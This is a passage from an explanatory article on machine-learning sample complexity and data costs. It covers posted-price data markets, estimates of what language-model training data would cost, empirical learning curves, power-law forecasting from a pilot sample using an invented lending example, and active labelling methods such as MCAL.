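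In this model, sellers arrive one at a time. Before each arrival, the buyer posts a price for every possible record, using its current classifier to judge how much each kind of record would help. The seller accepts if the price for their record covers their private cost. The buyer then learns the record and the cost and updates its classifier. To correct for the records it doesn't get, the buyer weights each purchase by one divided by the probability of making it, so a record it had a one-in-four chance of getting counts four times.

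Abernethy and colleagues proved that a buyer can keep its expected spending within B and reach an expected excess error of order

√(γ/B)

If every example had the same price c, a budget of B would buy B/c examples, and √(d/n) would become √(dc/B). This expression and the new bound both shrink as 1/√B, so halving the excess error takes four times as much money. In the new bound, γ has roughly the role of d, but it measures how expensive it is to buy the information the classifier needs. If costs are scaled so that the highest possible cost of a record is 1, γ lies between 0 and 1. Its value depends on the learning method and on how the sellers' costs relate to their data.

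A buyer who knows little about this relationship can use the square root of the average cost in place of γ. If the average cost is 0.1, the estimate is about 0.32. The real γ can be much smaller when the classifier doesn't need the expensive records, and it can approach zero while the average cost stays the same.

The buyer pays extra because it doesn't know the sellers' costs. Abernethy and colleagues also studied a version in which the buyer pays each seller exactly their cost, and judged the classifier on its average performance over the sequence of sellers. In that version the excess is of order γ/√B, which they proved is the best possible order. With γ = 0.32, and ignoring constants, a buyer who has to post prices needs about 3.2 times the budget for the same guarantee.

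The theorem doesn't apply directly to the lender's error rate, because it requires a smooth loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, while the VC bound is on the rate of mistakes. It also assumes that sellers can't invent data and that the buyer already has a rough estimate of γ. Like the other bounds, it has a constant in front that makes it better for comparing budgets than for setting one.

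### Pricing the data that language models used

Zhu and Kang instead start from the data that developers actually used. SkyRL-SQL, a language model trained to write database queries, needed $360 of computing, and they estimate that its 600 expert examples cost about $60,000, or $100 each. MiniMax-M1, a larger model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. At $100 each, those examples would cost $14 million. Even if $100 is ten times too high, the data would still cost about 17 times as much as the computing for SkyRL-SQL and 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1. The MiniMax-M1 figure assumes that people wrote the examples, although some may have come from other models.

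Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, did this for the much larger body of text that models learn from first. They estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, from scratch. Even with conservative wages, their estimates were 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. They use this result to argue that developers should pay the people who wrote the text.

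These estimates multiply a known number of examples or words by a price. They don't include ε or d and don't show how much data a given accuracy requires. If a model could have reached the same accuracy with half the text, Kandpal and Raffel's method would still price all of it.

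## How do those estimates compare with the data real classifiers need?

The √(d/n) bound on ERM's excess error falls as n^(−1/2). Researchers measure actual learning curves by training a classifier on samples of increasing size and testing it on held-out examples each time.

### Early tests of the bound

Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, trained small neural networks on artificial tasks with noiseless labels, for which the worst-case error is of order d/n. Their tasks came in pairs that differ only in the kind of input. In the majority task, the inputs are 50 yes/no values, and the right answer is yes if more than half are yes. In the threshold task, the inputs are 50 numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is yes if they add up to more than 25. A linear rule solves either task, and d is 51 for both.

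An earlier conference paper, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, describes the experiment. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each of 24 sample sizes from 40 to 500 and tested each network on 2,048 new examples. On the threshold task, the average error fell as 1/n and stayed within a small constant factor of the tighter of two theoretical bounds. On the majority task, it fell exponentially, dropping increasingly far below both bounds. A harder pair of tasks, which needed a hidden layer, showed the same difference, although the evidence for an exponential decline was weaker.

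The finite-class argument guarantees that error on yes/no inputs will eventually decline exponentially, but it can't explain this decline. Some linear rule disagrees with the majority rule on only one of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, so the guaranteed decline starts at around 10¹⁵ examples, but the networks needed only a few hundred. Theories of the time predicted exponential curves if there was a gap between zero error and the lowest error of any imperfect rule. Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of such a gap, and suggested that training may for some reason avoid the nearly perfect rules.

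### Curves from real data

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step. The researchers trained each method 25 times at each size, on different random splits of the data, and averaged the errors on held-out examples.

They tested whether each curve improves steadily and whether it flattens, meaning that further examples help less and less. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, 11.1% of the curves got significantly worse at some point as the training set grew, 10.3% failed to flatten steadily, and 14.3% had at least one of these problems. The tests are strict, so chance alone should flag at most 5%. In 7.1% of curves the error rose and had not recovered by the largest size, and in 4.4% it rose to a peak and then fell again.

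The share of curves with one of the problems is 1.5% for decision trees and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) have the same VC dimension because both return linear rules, but the share is 5.3% for logistic regression and 37.7% for LDA. LDA calculates its weights from the average and the spread of the features in each group. When there are about as many examples as features, the estimate of the spread is unreliable, and chance patterns can produce very large weights. Yan and colleagues found that the LDA peaks occur at about that sample size.

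Neither kind of curve contradicts the bound, which is an upper limit on the error and assumes empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A rising curve can still be below that limit. LDA also doesn't minimise the number of training errors, as ERM does, so more data can move it towards a rule that isn't the best in the class.

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, an earlier survey by Mohr and van Rijn (2022), described badly behaved curves as exceptions. Mohr worked on both papers. The survey's view relied on an older database with a quarter as many sample sizes, and the analysis compared only neighbouring sizes, so it missed slow rises. Most curves still have the expected shape. A lender who uses decision trees can probably ignore the exceptions, but one who uses LDA can't. Yan and colleagues ran all the methods with default settings and have not yet checked whether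 tuning would remove the problems.

A steadily improving curve also need not follow n^(−1/2), because a curve can fall and flatten at many different rates.

### Forecasting from a pilot sample

The practical alternative to the bound is to measure the start of the learning curve and extend it. The lender buys a small batch of loans and sets some aside for testing. From the rest it draws random subsets of several sizes, trains on each, and measures the test error. It repeats this many times for each size and averages the results. Then it finds the values of a, b and c for which the power law

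error = a + b × n^(−c)

comes closest to the measured errors, and uses the formula to forecast the error at larger n. The floor a is the error that remains with unlimited data, and c sets how quickly the curve approaches it. For ERM on a class with finite VC dimension, the floor is L* and the worst case is c = ½. Many popular methods, such as decision trees, can return more complicated rules as the data grow, so their exponent may be smaller.

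Suppose the lender buys 4,000 loans, keeps 2,000 for testing and trains decision trees on up to 2,000. The pilot errors in this table are invented. The last two columns show the best fits for c = 0.5 and c = 0.3.

| Training loans | Pilot error | c = 0.5 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28.1% | 28.1% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.1% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| 2,000 | 21.5% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
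| 10,000 | | 19.6% | 18.5% |
| 100,000 | | 18.5% | 16.1% |
| 1,000,000 | | 18.1% | 15.0% |
| Unlimited | | 18.0% | 13.8% |

Both curves match the pilot to within 0.13 percentage points. An error rate measured on 2,000 test loans has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so we can't tell from the pilot which curve is right. The curves' forecasts differ by about 1 point at five times the pilot size and by more than 2 points at 50 times.

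The difference is much larger when measured in loans. To reach an error of 19%, the lender needs about 24,000 loans if c is 0.5 and 7,000 if it is 0.3. To reach an error of 17%, it needs about 35,000 loans if c is 0.3, and no number of loans is enough if c is 0.5.

Some decisions depend less on the exponent c. With the prices from the last section, the best purchase is about 40,000 loans if c is 0.5 and 77,000 if it is 0.3, but buying the wrong one of these amounts costs the lender less than $2,000. Mohr and van Rijn also describe the point from which multiplying the data by some factor, such as two, improves the error by less than a chosen amount. Doubling the data improves the error by less than 1 point once the lender has about 2,200 loans if c is 0.5, or 6,600 if it is 0.3. To check whether it has reached this point, the lender only has to forecast the error for twice the data it has.

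### How far ahead do forecasts work?

Zhao, Liang and Zou (2022), in *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning*, simulated buying data by hiding most of the data in 383 datasets. They took 2,500 training examples and 500 test examples from each dataset, then used a pilot of 50, 100 or 200 examples to forecast the score that automated machine-learning software reaches with all 2,500. The score combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

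They compared a power law with a method that learns from other datasets how the start of a curve relates to its end. The table gives R², roughly the share of the variation between datasets that a forecast accounts for.

| Pilot size | Full training set compared with pilot | Power law | Learned from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 times larger | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 25 times | 0.55 | 0.63 |
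| 200 | 12.5 times | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The power law was about as good as the learned method at 12.5 times the pilot size, but of little use at 50 times. This comparison puts the power law at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues assumed that every curve ends at a perfect score. Noisy labels make a perfect score impossible, so the forecasts can be too optimistic. Forecasts were also worse for datasets with a rare category, since a small pilot contains few examples of it.

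Forecasting how much data a task needs was harder. Zhao and colleagues defined the data needed as the smallest sample that gives at least 99% of the performance reached with all 2,500 examples, and sorted the datasets by that size into five nearly equal groups. Random guessing would pick the right group 20% of the time. The power law did so 18% to 20% of the time, and the better of two learned methods 40% to 46%.

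For a fifth of the datasets, 104 examples or fewer were enough, and for three fifths, 430 or fewer. All of these datasets had fewer than 50 features. These sample sizes are much closer to the rule of ten examples per unit of VC dimension than to the textbook bound's 500,000 loans. The comparison is rough, because the classifiers were random forests (large collections of decision trees) and the study could not detect a need for more than 2,500 examples.

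Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, studied networks that use motion-sensor data to recognise a person's activity or where they carry their phone. They used six public datasets with 102.7 hours of recordings from 142 people, cut into one-second windows. For tasks with several categories, they trained on ten sample sizes from 35,000 to 350,000 windows. They report that a logarithmic curve, accuracy = a × ln(n) + b, fitted better than a power law.

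For four of the six datasets, the curve fitted to the four smallest sample sizes was on average within 5% of a curve fitted to nearly all the data. Those four sizes go up to 140,000 windows, so the curve was extrapolated to 2.5 times as many, or 350,000. The other two datasets needed seven sizes to come that close, so their curves were extrapolated to only 1.4 times as many windows. For one of them, PAMAP2, the curve fitted to the two smallest sizes gives an accuracy of 127% at 350,000 windows, while the curve fitted to all ten gives about 87%.

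These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 5% is the gap between two fitted curves, not between a forecast and a new measurement. A logarithmic curve rises forever, so it can't show where accuracy will level off, and a power law with a very small c has almost the same shape over a tenfold range of sizes. Kruzel and Klein describe splitting the data into training and test sets by window, not by person, and neighbouring windows overlap by half. If windows from one person ended up in both sets, accuracy on a new person would be lower than the test accuracy.

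The rule of ten examples per parameter would have been a poor guide here. The recurrent part of the network alone has about 200,000 parameters, so the rule would require two million windows. On one dataset with six activities, the network reached about 90% accuracy after training on 350,000 windows.

### Why do the exponents differ?

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, collects several explanations for the exponents. With limits on the label noise, c falls between ½, the agnostic rate, and 1, the realisable rate. If the only assumption is that the target function is smooth, c is 2s/(2s + k), where k is the number of features and s measures the smoothness. For ten features and s = 2, this is 0.29.

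Novikov also derives a power law without any hypothesis class. Suppose there are many types of applicant, and the lender's method gets a type right once it has seen one example of it. The error is then at most the probability that the next applicant is of a type the lender has not seen. If there are K equally common types, this probability falls exponentially, as e^(−n/K). If the kth most common type has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), there are always rare types left to find, and the probability of an unseen type falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), which is n^(−½) when β = 1.

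So a measured exponent of ½ doesn't confirm the VC explanation. Novikov concludes that we can't tell how a learner works from the shape of its learning curve, because quite different mechanisms produce the same shape.

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, try to explain why the error of large neural networks often falls so slowly. They build on *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), which considers a network chosen at random from all those that fit the training data. If some small network, the teacher, would label every case correctly, the number of examples the random network needs depends mainly on how many parameters the teacher has and how many values each can take, and only weakly on the random network's width. For a teacher with 1,000 parameters stored in 4 bits each, their version of this result implies that about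 55,500 examples are enough for an error of 5% with 95% confidence.

Real tasks rarely have a small perfect teacher, so Dziugaite and Roy define a function C(ε), the number of parameters in the smallest network whose error is within ε of the Bayes error. A larger teacher is more accurate, but matching it takes more examples. If the Bayes error is zero, the error of a randomly chosen network is at most of order

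ε + √(ε × C(ε)/n)

for whichever ε makes this smallest. If C(ε) grows as ε^(−p), the two terms are equal when ε = n^(−1/(p+1)), so the error falls at that rate. The table shows how much extra data each exponent implies.

| Source of the exponent | c | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Finite d, some rule makes no errors | 1 | 2 times |
| Finite d, nothing assumed | 0.5 | 4 times |
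| Rare types of case, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Smooth function of 10 features, s = 2 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| Smallest teacher grows as ε^(−9) | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

Dziugaite and Roy also use the formula in reverse. If the measured error falls more slowly than n^(−1/(p+1)), then C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−p), and they take this as evidence that standard benchmarks are complex. The inference depends on real training doing at least as well as their idealised random choice. If it does worse, the error may fall slowly because of the training method instead of the data. Their numerical bounds are also loose. On handwritten digits, a teacher with 3,167 parameters and a 14.5% error gives a bound of 37.4%. Even that figure requires that rounding the teacher's weights to 4 bits does no harm, which they had not tested.

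### Choosing which examples to label

All of these curves are for random samples, which often include many examples whose labels the learner could already have predicted. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled.

Suppose that applicants default exactly when their income is below some threshold, which the lender doesn't know. Random sampling takes 74 labels for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The lender can instead sample 74 applicants without their outcomes, sort them by income and ask for the outcome of the middle one. If that applicant defaulted, so did everyone with a lower income, and the lender only has to search the upper half. There are 75 places where the threshold could fall, and each answer roughly halves the number that remain, so at most seven labels reveal all 74 outcomes and give the same guarantee.

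For an error of 0.5%, the lender needs 738 applicants but only 10 labels. Each extra label halves the remaining uncertainty, so the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. Novikov lists active selection as one of the few conditions under which learning curves are exponential. Active selection reduces only the number of labels needed, so it matters when unlabelled cases are cheap to collect.

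This method fails if the labels are noisy, because a single unusual applicant can send the search to the wrong half. Repeating questions helps, but not always enough. In the earlier example with 11 types of applicant whose outcomes are nearly coin tosses, the lender needs about 100 labels per type to detect a bias of 0.05, or 1,100 in total, whatever order it collects them in. So if we assume nothing about the noise, √(d/n) is still the best rate that can be guaranteed, even with active learning.

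Active learning can also be slow even when the labels contain no noise. Suppose applicants default only if their income falls within a narrow range that contains 1% of them. Until the lender finds a default, each label rules out only incomes close to the one it checked, so it may need about 100 labels to find the range. After that, it can find both ends quickly.

A lender that chooses which examples to label can't estimate its error from them in the usual way, because they include too many difficult cases. It needs a separate random test set. It also has to retrain its classifier repeatedly to choose the next examples, and with large networks this can cost more than it saves on labels.

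*Minimum Cost Active Labeling* (Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan, 2020) presents MCAL, a method that accounts for the cost of retraining the classifier. It aims to label every image in a fixed collection as cheaply as possible while keeping the overall share of wrong labels within a limit, such as 5%. People label some of the images to train a classifier, the classifier labels the images it is most confident about, and people label the rest. If the classifier labels 60% of the collection and gets 8% of those wrong, the overall error is 4.8%, counting the human labels as correct.

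MCAL starts with human labels for a random 5% of the images as a test set and another 1% for training. In each round, people label the images that the classifier is least sure about. MCAL then retrains the classifier, updates its forecasts of the training cost and of the error for different numbers of labels, and uses these forecasts to estimate the lowest total cost. It stops when another batch of labels would raise the total cost.

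The error forecast is a power law multiplied by a factor that makes it fall faster at large training set sizes. It fitted better than a plain power law on the CIFAR-10 photographs. MCAL updates the forecast in every round, so it doesn't have to extrapolate far from the first few samples. Qiu and colleagues report that the estimates can be unstable for about the first three rounds.

For some collections, MCAL cost up to six times less than having people label everything. Actively choosing images saved only 20% to 32% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so much of the largest saving came from letting the classifier label images. The classifier labelled the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, the easiest set, and a little over half of CIFAR-10.

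Small batches let the classifier choose examples to label more carefully but require more retraining. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, reaching 20,000 labels in batches of 1,000 takes 4.2 times as much computing as in batches of 5,000. The batch size changed the classifier's error by less than 1% in their tests, so MCAL switches to larger batches once its forecasts are stable. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, MCAL estimated that training would be too expensive and had people label almost all of the images.
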